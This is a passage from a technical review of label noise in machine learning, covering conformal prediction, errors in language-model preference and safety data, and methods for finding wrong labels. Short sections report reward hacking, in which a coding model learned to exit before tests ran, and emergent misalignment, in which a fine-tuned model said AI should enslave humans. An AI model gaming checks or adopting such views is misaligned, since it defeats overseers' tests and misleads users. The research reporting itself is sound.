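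2. The developer multiplies the number of photographs plus one by the promised rate and rounds up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the eighth-smallest score, 0.75, becomes the threshold.
3. For a new photograph, the set contains every answer with a score of at most 0.75, which means a probability of at least 25%. If the model gives 60% to "cat", 30% to "dog" and 10% to "fox", the set is {cat, dog}.

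The coverage guarantee holds for any model, as long as the calibration examples and the new ones come from the same source. A bad model produces larger prediction sets. But the guarantee is only an average over all inputs, and if the calibration labels are noisy, it applies to similarly noisy labels.

#### Two wrong labels with opposite effects

A single wrong label can raise or lower the threshold. Suppose one of the photographs with a score of 0.05 shows a cat, but an annotator labels it a fox, to which the model assigns a probability of only 2%. Its score becomes 0.98, which raises the eighth-smallest score to 0.92 and expands the set for the new photograph to {cat, dog, fox}. The guarantee still holds, but the larger set is less useful.

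Suppose instead that the photograph with a score of 0.92 shows a fox, but the model gives "dog" a probability of 85% and the annotator also labels it a dog. Its score falls to 0.15 and the threshold to 0.45. The new set is just {cat}, which is too small for the coverage guarantee. Annotation errors make the sets too large when the model gives the wrong label a low probability, and too small when it gives that label a high probability.

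#### Which errors keep the promise intact

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, tested conformal prediction with noisy labels on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 50 people. They treated the majority label as the truth and calibrated with one annotator's labels, which were wrong about 5% of the time. With a coverage guarantee of 90%, the prediction sets contained the true label about 93% of the time.

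They concluded that users "should feel safe deploying conformal prediction even with noisy labels", except in some unusual cases. Their later titles and abstracts are more qualified. Feldman, Einbinder and colleagues (2023) limited the claim in their title, *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Dispersive Label Noise*, to noise that spreads the labels out and makes them harder to predict.

The full version, *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024), states the condition exactly. Coverage of the true labels is at least the promised rate if, for every threshold, noisy labels are no more likely than true ones to score below it. Uniform noise meets this condition when the model ranks the possible answers in the right order. The developer can't check the condition directly without the true labels.

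In a simulation with ten classes and 5% of the labels wrong, uniform errors raised coverage from 90% to around 94%, but relabelling members of the rarest class as the most common one lowered it below the promised 90%. The researchers point out that this second kind of error is plausible in medicine, where annotators may label a rare abnormal scan "normal". In tasks where the label is a number, the prediction sets also became too narrow when errors pulled the labels towards the average, as might happen if annotators avoid extreme ratings.

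A coverage guarantee can hold overall while failing completely for a small group. If 3% of patients have a condition that annotators always label "normal", the prediction sets could leave out the true answer for all of them. Overall coverage would still be 90.2% if the sets covered 93% of everyone else.

#### How far coverage can fall

The damage has a limit if the calibration labels and the labels that annotators would give to new cases come from the same process. A prediction set can miss the true label only if it misses the noisy label or the noisy label is wrong. With a target coverage of 90% and a noise rate of 5%, true coverage is therefore at least 85%, whatever the pattern of errors. A developer who wants to guarantee 90% at this noise rate can aim for 95%.

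This remedy doesn't work when the promised coverage is too close to 100%. To guarantee 99.9% coverage with 1% of the labels wrong, the developer would have to aim for 100.9%, which is impossible. Conformal prediction with noisy labels can therefore support a modest claim much more easily than a claim that failures are very rare.

### Corrections for known noise

Later work has mostly tried to shrink prediction sets that label noise has made too large. Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, say such sets are often too cautious and introduce methods that adapt to the noise. When the prediction is a number, *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) likewise reports that ignoring the noise gives very wide intervals.

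One correction, which *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) sets out, assumes that a known share ε of the calibration labels were replaced at random. For any threshold, the developer measures how often the sets contain the noisy label, and how often they would contain a label picked at random. Then

true coverage = (noisy coverage − ε × random coverage) / (1 − ε)

Suppose there are ten possible answers, ε is 10%, and the sets hold two answers on average and contain the noisy label 90% of the time. A random label would fall in the set 20% of the time, so true coverage is (0.90 − 0.02) / 0.90, or about 98%. The developer can lower the threshold until this figure falls to 90%. With a finite calibration set, the guarantee is slightly weaker because the measured coverage is an estimate.

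The method suits cases where someone added the noise on purpose. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) considers people who randomise their own labels to protect their privacy, so the developer knows the noise rate exactly. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to data that arrive one item at a time and updates the threshold after each item. Its correction also requires uniform noise with a known rate, and other kinds of noise are left to future work.

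*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) deliberately mixes random labels into the calibration labels used for choosing treatments. Those calibration labels are themselves estimates, because nobody observes which treatment would have been best for a given person. Adding random labels makes the sets of treatments larger, and adding enough can restore the promised coverage when the estimated labels alone would have made the sets too small.

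A developer who doesn't know the pattern of errors could make things worse by applying a correction designed for uniform noise. That correction shrinks the prediction sets on the assumption that they are too large. If annotators have been labelling rare abnormal cases "normal", the sets may already be too small, and the correction would shrink them further.

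## Errors in the preference, safety and reward data of language models

Language models write open-ended replies, so developers can't train them only on a list of right answers. Much of their later training relies on labels that compare two replies, mark a reply as harmful, or record whether an answer passed a check. A wrong label has a different effect in each case.

### From preferences to rewards

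A preference pair is a prompt with two replies and a label recording which reply an annotator preferred. Developers can use many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out the usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, that the chance of a person preferring one reply depends on the difference between the scores:

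P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reply that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

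Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. For mathematics and code, developers often replace preferences with an automatic checker, which uses an answer key or software tests to give each answer a reward of 1 or 0.

Suppose everyone would prefer a certain safe reply to an unsafe one, but a share ε of the labels are swapped at random. The reward model fits these labels best when the safe reply leads by ln((1 − ε)/ε). This lead shrinks as ε grows, but the safe reply still ranks first until half the labels are wrong. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either reply and the penalty has weight β, ideal training ends with

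odds of the safe reply = ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β)

| Labels swapped | Lead of the safe reply | Unsafe replies, strong penalty (β = 0.5) | Unsafe replies, weak penalty (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.2% | almost none |
| 20% | 1.4 | 5.9% | almost none |
| 40% | 0.4 | 30.8% | 1.7% |

The reward model ranks this pair correctly in every row, so a test of its rankings would show no errors. But the language model trained with it could be safe or quite unsafe, depending on the noise rate and the penalty. In the ideal case, DPO reaches the same end point, but training on limited data may not.

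### Audits of safety data

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for wrong labels in 11 datasets that developers can use to make language models harmless. Seven came from one collection of about two million online comments, each labelled for traits such as toxicity and threats. The other four contained conversations with chatbots. An algorithm compared each label with the labels of similar texts and flagged those that didn't fit. In one flagged conversation, a user asked how to hack Amazon for free books and the chatbot replied that there was no legal way to do so, yet the label was "unsafe".

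The algorithm flagged an average of 6.16% of labels, ranging from 2.22% for obscene comments to 15.11% for Anthropic's data on harmlessness. Zhu and colleagues call these label errors, but people had not checked most of them. For toxic comments, human reviewers for the study found 415 errors among 1,000 flagged labels and 189 among 1,000 that the algorithm had passed.

These counts imply a much higher noise rate than the published one. The algorithm had flagged only 4.82% of the toxicity labels, so the unflagged ones matter far more to the total:

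0.0482 × 41.5% + 0.9518 × 18.9% ≈ 20%

By the reviewers' standard, about a fifth of the toxicity labels were wrong, and the algorithm would catch only about one in ten of those errors. The researchers reported that it caught 68.71%, but that figure applies to a sample in which half the comments were flagged. Some of the apparent labeling errors may be disagreement about where to draw the line, since a comment counted as toxic if at least 30% of its original annotators had called it toxic.

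Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), one of the most widely used sets of preference pairs. They examined it by hand and with automated tools, trained models on it, and read the 100 most influential papers that cite it. They found poor-quality data and problems with how the dataset's makers had conceived of harm. Both can lead a model to behave more safely towards some demographic groups than others. Correcting individual labels would not fix the problems with how the makers conceived of harm.

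### When "safer" is taken to mean "safe"

In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred reply in a safety comparison is the less harmful of the two. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports that GPT-4o-mini, judging each reply separately, classed 82.2% of the preferred replies in 43,452 pairs as unsafe. In 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF, it classed 87.2% of the rejected replies as safe. Only 16% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 8% of the HH-RLHF pairs had a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one.

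In one HH-RLHF example, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, and the annotator preferred a reply that agrees to help over one that politely refuses. The annotator was probably judging helpfulness, but a developer who uses the pair for safety training will teach the model to comply.

To test the judge, the researchers labelled 200 other replies by hand and found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the model had rated as safe a reply that they considered unsafe. If it made similar mistakes on PKU-SafeRLHF, the true share of unsafe preferred replies would be higher than 82.2%.

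An annotator who must choose between two harmful replies can correctly pick the milder one, so most of these labels are not annotation errors. The mistake comes when a developer treats the choice as approval, much as the developer of the hospital algorithm treated cost as a measure of need. Such a pair is still somewhat informative, but it teaches the model to prefer mild harm to severe harm, not to refuse.

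Zhu and colleagues' results show that a comparison between two replies reveals little about either reply alone. They split Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, labelling each preferred conversation "harmless" and each rejected one "harmful". A small language model trained on these labels was 49.7% accurate on similarly labelled test data, which is no better than guessing. The algorithm therefore flagged 15.11% of the labels in this dataset in large part because of how the researchers converted the data.

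### Why estimates for the same data differ

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates noise rates with Cleanlab, a program for flagging labels that conflict with a model's predictions. *RLTHF* (2025) simply counts the pairs in which a reward model preferred the reply that the human had rejected. The next table compares these estimates with the earlier ones, although the researchers did not all use the same version or part of each dataset.

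| Data | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Labels flagged by Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | 39.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Pairs where a reward model preferred the other reply (*RLTHF*) | 25% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | Labels unlike those of similar texts (Zhu and colleagues) | 15.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Rejected replies judged safe (*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*) | 87.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Labels flagged by Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | 1.4% |
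| PKU-SafeRLHF | Labels unlike those of similar texts (Zhu and colleagues) | 4.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Preferred replies judged unsafe (*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*) | 82.2% |

The figures for PKU-SafeRLHF can all be correct. Pan and colleagues used the dataset's ratings of harm severity for each reply, and these ratings may be highly consistent even if most of the preferred replies are harmful.

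The HH-RLHF figures of 39% and 25% count a model's disagreement with a label as human error. Suppose that 90% of the labels are correct, that a reward model picks the better reply in 80% of pairs, and that the errors in the labels are independent of the model's. The model will disagree with the label on 26% of pairs (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), although only 10% of the labels are wrong. More than two thirds of those disagreements will be the model's errors.

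The annotator and the model will also often disagree when the two replies are about equally good, since neither has much basis for choosing. Pan and colleagues estimated a label error rate of 47.8% for SHP, another collection of human preferences. It seems more likely that the model often couldn't predict which reply people would prefer than that nearly half the labels were wrong, which would make them little better than coin tosses.

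Researchers often cite noise rates without explaining these differences. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) says that preference datasets may contain over 20% noisy labels, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that most real annotation noise falls between 5% and 20%. Both figures seem plausible, but a developer can't tell from them how many labels a careful judge would change.

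### Experiments with flipped preferences

Researchers usually measure the effect of noise by swapping some of the labels in a preference dataset and training on the result. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, swapped up to 40% of the safety preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF. Models trained with DPO became markedly worse as the share of swapped labels rose. Methods designed for noisy data held up better, but most also deteriorated at 40%.

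*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar experiment on general preferences. The researchers trained models on data with some labels flipped and compared each model's replies with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% would mean that the flips had not made the replies worse. The win rate of ordinary DPO was 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped.

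A developer who knows the flip rate can correct the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the formula, in which L(recorded) is the usual loss and L(reversed) is the loss if the label were the other way round:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × L(recorded) − ε × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the terms from the flipped labels cancel and leave the loss for correct labels, but chance variation has a larger effect. With 40% of labels flipped, the formula multiplies the loss for the recorded label by 3 and subtracts twice the loss for the reversed label. At 50%, the formula is undefined because its denominator is zero.

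In the same experiment, this correction raised the average win rate from 40.7% to 45.3%, recovering about half of the loss. Another established method, cDPO, averaged 36.8%, worse than no correction. The researchers' own method scored between 53.4% and 55.1% at every flip rate. Removing all the flips should bring a model back to about 50%, so some of this method's advantage must come from other improvements to the training.

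Yang and colleagues' results without added label flips support the same conclusion. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a safety judge rated 26.6% of replies unsafe after DPO and 6.6% after DPO with the correction above. The original labels may have been noisy, or the corrected loss may have trained the model harder. Better results from a "robust" method are therefore weak evidence about how many labels were wrong.

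#### A reward model trained on random labels

Afsharrad and colleagues found that a reward model's safety scores could withstand heavy corruption of its training ratings. Annotators had compared pairs of replies on a seven-level scale, from much worse to much better. The researchers replaced some of these ratings with random ones, trained the reward model and tested how often it preferred the better reply.

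| Ratings replaced | Approximate share of pairs now favouring the wrong reply | Safety score | Average over four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 89.7% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 88.5% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 87.8% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 74.3% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 48.0% | 53.2% |

The second column follows from the seven-level scale, on which three levels favour each reply and one is a tie. A random rating therefore favours the wrong reply three times in seven, so replacing half the ratings is roughly like flipping 21% of a set of ordinary preferences. That is still a lot of noise, but the lower figure makes the result less surprising.

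Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences are clearer than others and so survive more corruption. This may well be true of the blatant cases in a standard test, but it applies less to borderline harm. The test also measured only whether the reward model ranked replies correctly.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) shows that a developer who checks only how accurately a reward model ranks replies can miss much of the damage from wrong labels. Researchers trained reward models on HH-RLHF with up to half the labels swapped. One small model's accuracy stayed above 61% until 30% of the labels were swapped, but the average gap between its scores for the better and worse replies had already halved at 16%. For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33%.

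The scores also came to depend more on reply length. Their correlation with length was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 when half the labels were swapped. With half swapped, the labels contained no information about which reply was better, but the scores were still not random.

#### Random flips and length-dependent flips

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random label flips with flips that depend on length. With 20% random flips, two training methods each lost about a fifth of their original score on a test of general helpfulness. SimPO fell from 32.1% to 25.1%, and GAPO, the researchers' own method, fell from 35.7% to 27.8%.

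In a separate experiment on HH-RLHF, the researchers chose which labels to flip by the length of the replies, so that the data favoured shorter ones. Dr.DPO, a noise-robust method that had performed well with random flips, did worse than ordinary DPO once 20% or more of the labels were flipped this way. A likely reason is that such methods give more weight to labels that fit the overall pattern, and these errors formed a pattern of their own.

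GAPO got worse more gradually under both kinds of flip, but even with random flips it was poor at telling correct labels from wrong ones. When 20% of the labels were flipped, 30.1% of the labels were wrong in the fifth of the data that it rated as least reliable, compared with 16.9% in the fifth that it rated as most reliable.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise reports that the accuracy of existing methods fell sharply when the chance of a label being flipped depended on features such as length. The paper's own method, which learns how likely each label is to be flipped, did better because the simulated errors followed features that it could represent. Real annotators' errors may depend on features that nobody has thought to include.

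### Does cleaning the labels help?

Zhu and colleagues trained small language models on either the original or the cleaned labels, then tested them on items where the two sets of labels agreed. Cleaning raised accuracy from 48.0% to 63.2% for the converted Anthropic pairs, but only from 90.2% to 91.3% for PKU-SafeRLHF and from 91.6% to 92.1% for BeaverTails, a related safety dataset. Cleaning helped most where the original labels were almost useless. The test excluded items where the two sets of labels disagreed, and the correctness of the cleaning matters most for those items.

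In the human review of toxic comments, reviewers agreed with only 415 of the 1,000 proposed label changes. Accepting all 1,000 would have corrected 415 labels and spoiled 585.

Even so, the model trained on cleaned toxicity labels did better on the comments people had reviewed. Its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments it caught with the share of its toxic verdicts that were right, rose from 47.3% to 53.9%. About nine tenths of the proposed changes relabeled "non-toxic" comments as "toxic", so the cleaning probably made the model stricter. Strictness can be useful in a safety filter, but it doesn't mean the labels became more accurate.

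*RLTHF* tests preference labels more directly. The researchers reversed every label that conflicted with their reward model's prediction, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a dataset of summaries. DPO then produced better models than it had with the original labels. The researchers conclude that they corrected more labels than they spoiled. This is plausible, but labels that match one reward model are also more consistent, which could make them easier to learn even if some are wrong.

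Pan and colleagues left suspect labels out instead of reversing them. With 20% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF flipped, their method reduced the reward model's squared error from 0.089 to 0.057. It made much less difference to the language models trained with the reward model. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, one model's safety score rose from 72.7% to 74.5% and another's from 95.3% to 96.5%. On a test of toxic replies, the first model's safety score rose from 21.7% to 26.8%, so it remained unsafe. The comparison doesn't include a language model trained with a reward model that learned from unflipped labels, so it can't show how much of the effect of the flipped labels the method removed.

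### Faulty checkers in reinforcement learning

An automatic checker has a false alarm rate A, the share of correct answers it rejects, and a miss rate B, the share of wrong answers it accepts. If its errors are random, a correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − A and a wrong one earns B. The difference is 1 − A − B, the same quantity that measured a grader's quality in testing. With A at 10% and B at 5%, correct answers earn 0.85 more on average. Training is slower and less steady, but it still favors correct answers.

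An error in an answer key is less random, since it recurs every time the question comes up. A common training method has the model attempt each question several times and reinforces the attempts that score above their average. If the model never gives the wrong answer in the key, all its attempts score 0 and it learns nothing from that question. If it sometimes gives that answer, training makes the mistake more likely.

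In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, by reinforcement learning and reported that it improved even with bad rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards, 24.1 points when they rewarded wrong answers, and 21.4 points with random rewards. Models from other families, such as Llama, mostly did not improve with bad rewards.

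Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out abilities that the Qwen model already had. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that the model had also seen the test questions before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. The original result is therefore poor evidence that answer keys don't matter.

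A flaw that a model can exploit is much more damaging than random error. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a coding model whose training environment had such flaws. One allowed a program to pass by exiting before all the tests had run. The model learned to do this during training and came to do it widely, because it was easier than solving the problems.

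Measuring the checker's miss rate on ordinary programs would not have revealed this danger. Suppose one wrong program in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the checker, and the checker catches the rest. The miss rate starts at 0.1%, but training rewards the exploit each time it succeeds, which makes it more common, and the miss rate can approach 100%. A developer therefore has to keep testing the checker on the model's current outputs.

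### Incorrect advice and emergent misalignment

Wrong training data can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) called this "emergent misalignment". They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. One such answer was that AI should enslave humans.

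The researchers also trained a model on equally insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class. This model did not show the broader misbehaviour, so the faulty code alone was not the cause. The misbehaviour seems to depend on what kind of assistant would write such code in that situation.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on mixtures of correct and deliberately incorrect advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. Broad misbehaviour appeared when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the advice was incorrect, depending on the subject.

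Those shares are higher than most credible noise rates for the safety data above. Accidental errors are also less consistent than the errors in these experiments. A tired annotator may approve one bad answer about medicine and reject the next, whereas the researchers' incorrect examples all showed an assistant giving bad advice. Scattered mistakes are therefore less likely to teach a model that it is a careless or malicious assistant.

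This comparison is reassuring only about scattered errors. If a developer fine-tunes a model on a small set of answers from one unreliable source, most of the answers on some subject could be wrong in the same way. The overall noise rate would not reveal this. The data can also be unsafe without causing broad misbehaviour, since a model can learn to give dangerous medical advice while behaving normally on other subjects.

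### Labels that people can't judge well

Some errors are systematic because the annotators lack the knowledge or time to notice them. Suppose annotators compare a confident reply that recommends the wrong dose of a drug with a hesitant reply that recommends the right one. They can't check the dose, and 70% prefer the confident reply.

The reward model then learns that confident replies are better on such questions. By the formula at the start of this section, a language model trained with the weak penalty of 0.1 would give the confident reply more than 99.9% of the time, even though only 70% of annotators make the mistake of preferring it. The same penalty made random swaps almost harmless, but here it amplifies the annotators' mistake.

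In 2023, OpenAI researchers studied what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the model it trains. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. They then calculated how much of the gap in ability the larger model had recovered:

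share recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

For example, if the supervisor is 60% accurate and the student is 75% accurate, but the student would be 90% accurate with correct labels, it has recovered half the gap. In the experiments, the students usually did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's level when the researchers used a loss that reinforced its own confident answers. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the students typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

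The larger model's success on language tasks depended on its already having a good grasp of the task and not copying all of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be easier to copy, because a model trained on human writing has seen many examples of how people think. A very capable model could then be better at predicting what annotators would approve than what is true.

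The models in that study are now old, and people already have trouble judging the work of current ones. Even FrontierMath's expert reviewers apparently missed most of its faulty problems. If annotators overlook a harmful detail in a long reply, there may be no proof that would reveal the mistake. The developer then needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same people's judgement, such as a measured outcome or a review by a specialist with much more time.

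## Finding wrong labels in a dataset

Most developers can't afford to have experts relabel a whole dataset, so they use programs to choose which labels people should check. A program has high precision if most of the labels it flags are wrong, and high recall if it flags most of the wrong labels. High precision saves reviewers' time, but recall matters more to a safety claim because errors the program misses stay in the data. However, recall is much harder to measure than precision.

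### Confident learning

Cleanlab, the flagging program, uses a method called confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) introduced in *Confident Learning*. It needs the dataset's labels and, for each item, a model's probabilities for the possible labels. The model must not have trained on that item, since it could have memorised the label. The researchers therefore split the data into four parts, trained a model on three, used it to predict labels for the fourth, and repeated this until every item had a prediction.

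Suppose annotators have labelled six chatbot replies "safe" and four "harmful". A model gives these probabilities:

| Given label | Model's probability that each reply is safe |
|---|---|
| Safe | 95%, 90%, 90%, 80%, 55%, 10% |
| Harmful | 80%, 60%, 30%, 10% |

Confident learning then works as follows:

1. It sets a threshold for each class, which is the average probability that the model gives to a label among the items that carry it. For "safe" this is 70%. The replies labelled "harmful" have probabilities of harm of 20%, 40%, 70% and 90%, so the threshold for "harmful" is 55%.
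2. It counts a reply as probably safe if the probability of "safe" is at least 70%, and as probably harmful if the probability of "harmful" is at least 55%. It leaves out replies that reach neither threshold. With more classes, an item can reach several thresholds, and the most probable of those classes wins.
3. It scales up the counts to cover the replies it left out. Of the five counted replies labelled "safe", one is probably harmful, which suggests 1.2 errors among all six. One of the three counted replies labelled "harmful" is probably safe, which suggests 1.3 errors among all four. The estimated noise rate is therefore about 25%.
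4. It ranks the suspects by the probability of the given label minus the probability of the most likely alternative. The "safe" reply with a 10% probability of being safe comes first, at −80 points, followed by the "harmful" reply with an 80% probability of being safe, at −60.

| | Probably safe | Probably harmful | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "safe" | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Labelled "harmful" | 1 | 2 | 1 |

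The model gives another reply labelled "harmful" a 60% probability of being safe. The method doesn't flag it, because 60% is below the threshold for safe replies. Each class has its own threshold because a model may be generally less sure about one class than another.

#### Where confident learning fails

Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others under three conditions. The noise must depend only on the true class, each label must be more common on items of its own class than on items of any other class, and the model's probabilities must be accurate enough to fall on the right side of the method's thresholds.

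Clustered errors violate the first condition. In the earlier road example, annotators labelled 600 of 1,000 wheelchair users "cyclist". A model trained on the rest of the data could learn the same pattern and give every wheelchair user a 60% probability of being a cyclist. Both thresholds would be above 99%, because the model's predictions for everyone else are near-certain. No wheelchair user would reach either threshold, so confident learning would flag none of the 600 errors. Ranking the whole dataset as in step 4 would be worse, because the 400 correct labels would rank as the most suspicious.

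*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) compares confident learning with a review of every page in RVL-CDIP, a dataset of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories. The review found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. In the test set, the review found that 11.8% were wrong, but confident learning estimated only 2% to 6% and caught less than a quarter of the errors.

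The best published model agrees with 98.8% of RVL-CDIP's test labels, so it must reproduce about nine tenths of the wrong ones. A model that predicts the annotators' mistakes this well is little help in finding them. Duplicates may help explain why it reproduces them, since 35.2% of the test pages have a near-copy in the training set, and the copy may carry the same wrong label. But the original dataset did not define its categories, so some of the errors depend on the definitions that Larson and Leach supplied.

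Recall was also low on ImageNet, where the experts' estimates in the 2021 audit by Northcutt and colleagues imply that confident learning flagged only about three in ten errors. A short list of flagged labels is therefore not evidence that a dataset is clean.

### Models that have memorised the errors

A developer who takes over a finished model may not be able to train four more to get held-out predictions. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) reports that most methods other than confident learning work better without held-out predictions. But this can't be true when the model has memorised its labels, because such a model predicts the wrong labels as readily as the right ones.

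Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, looked for a sign of error that survives memorisation. For each training example, they calculated the gradient, which describes how each of the model's internal numbers would have to change to fit the label better. Memorising a label makes the gradient small but largely preserves its pattern, meaning which numbers would change most. The procedure has three steps:

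1. Average the patterns of all the examples that carry each label.
2. For each example, find the other class whose average its pattern most resembles, and recalculate the pattern as if the example carried that class's label.
3. Flag the example if it fits the new class better than it fitted the old one.

The researchers tested this on the version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabelled 40% of the images, using two networks that had memorised almost all of the wrong labels. Checking where the networks' predictions differed from the labels caught at most 1% of the errors. The gradient method caught 61% with one network and 72% with the other, and at least 97% of the images it flagged were mislabelled. On the harder CIFAR-100, it caught 31% and 45% of the errors.

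Confident learning separated right labels from wrong ones about as well as the new method, but took about 100 times as much computation. Li and colleagues also found that a copy of the model saved early in training was easier to audit than the finished one, so a developer who expects to check the labels should keep an early copy. The new method still misses many errors. Because it builds its class averages from the given labels, it could also have trouble with a small group that annotators consistently mislabelled.

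### Item response theory

These methods suit datasets in which each label marks a class with many similar examples, but not most exams, where option B on one question has nothing to do with option B on the next. For exams, researchers can instead compare many models' answers to each question. Stronger models are more likely to know the right answer, so they should match the answer key more often than weaker models on a sound question and less often when the key is wrong.

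Item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams, turns this idea into a formula. The version with four parameters for each question is

P(model matches the key) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply success depends on ability. The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model matches the answer key, perhaps by guessing. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely strong model matches it. A sound question should have a ceiling near 1, however difficult it is, and a question with a wrong key should have a ceiling near 0.

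For example, let a be 2, b be 0 and c be 25%, as with four options:

| | Weak model (θ = −1) matches the key | Strong model (θ = 1) matches the key |
|---|---|---|
| Sound key (d = 1) | 34% | 91% |
| Wrong key (d = 0) | 22% | 3% |

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the two ceilings to rank questions by how suspicious they are. They first estimated each model's ability from questions on which stronger models generally did better. They then fitted the formula to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, choosing the best a, b and c each time. The score for a question is

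Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

where ℓ is the average logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to what each model actually did. A positive score means that a wrong key explains the answers better.

Suppose only two models answer the question in the table, and the weak one matches the key while the strong one doesn't. If the key is right, these results have probabilities of 34% and 9%, and their logarithms average −1.75. If the key is wrong, the probabilities are 22% and 97%, and the average is −0.77. The score is the difference, 0.98, so the question is suspicious. With two models this could easily be chance, so the method needs many models.

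#### What 95% precision means here

Land and Bikel looked for wrong labels in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. Three of the benchmarks test knowledge or mathematics, and four ask which reply to a prompt is best. In one flagged item, the reply marked as best was one claiming that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels.

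That figure depends on how the researchers decided which labels were wrong. Reviewing about 20,000 items by hand was impractical, so GPT-5.4 judged each label after reading arguments from strong models for and against it. The 95% excludes items it classed as matters of opinion. People checked the top of the list and found that GPT-5.4 identified many real errors but sometimes upheld a label when the choice was subjective.

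GPT-5.4 may also share mistakes with the other strong models whose answers made an item look suspicious. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers removed GPT-5.4's own answers from the data, but the models could still all make the same mistake. The 95% therefore partly measures agreement among strong models.

Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the label is much simpler and did almost as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. The formula was more useful further down the list, but it needs a large panel of models. Its precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

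The method missed over two fifths of the items that were wrong or subjective, going by GPT-5.4's verdicts. GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the 874 items with a positive score to be faulty in this way, or about 700 items. It judged only 3% of the other items faulty, but there were more than 18,000 of them, so the method missed about 550 faulty items.

Item response theory can't evaluate an item on which all the models gave the same answer, because such an item doesn't distinguish strong models from weak ones. The researchers removed 1,685 of these items before fitting the formula. In most of them, every model's answer matched the label, so the method could not have found any errors in those labels.

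The method can also flag correct labels on very hard questions. It flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam whose answer key the researchers assumed was right. On these questions, weak models had apparently guessed, while strong ones had settled on the same plausible wrong option.

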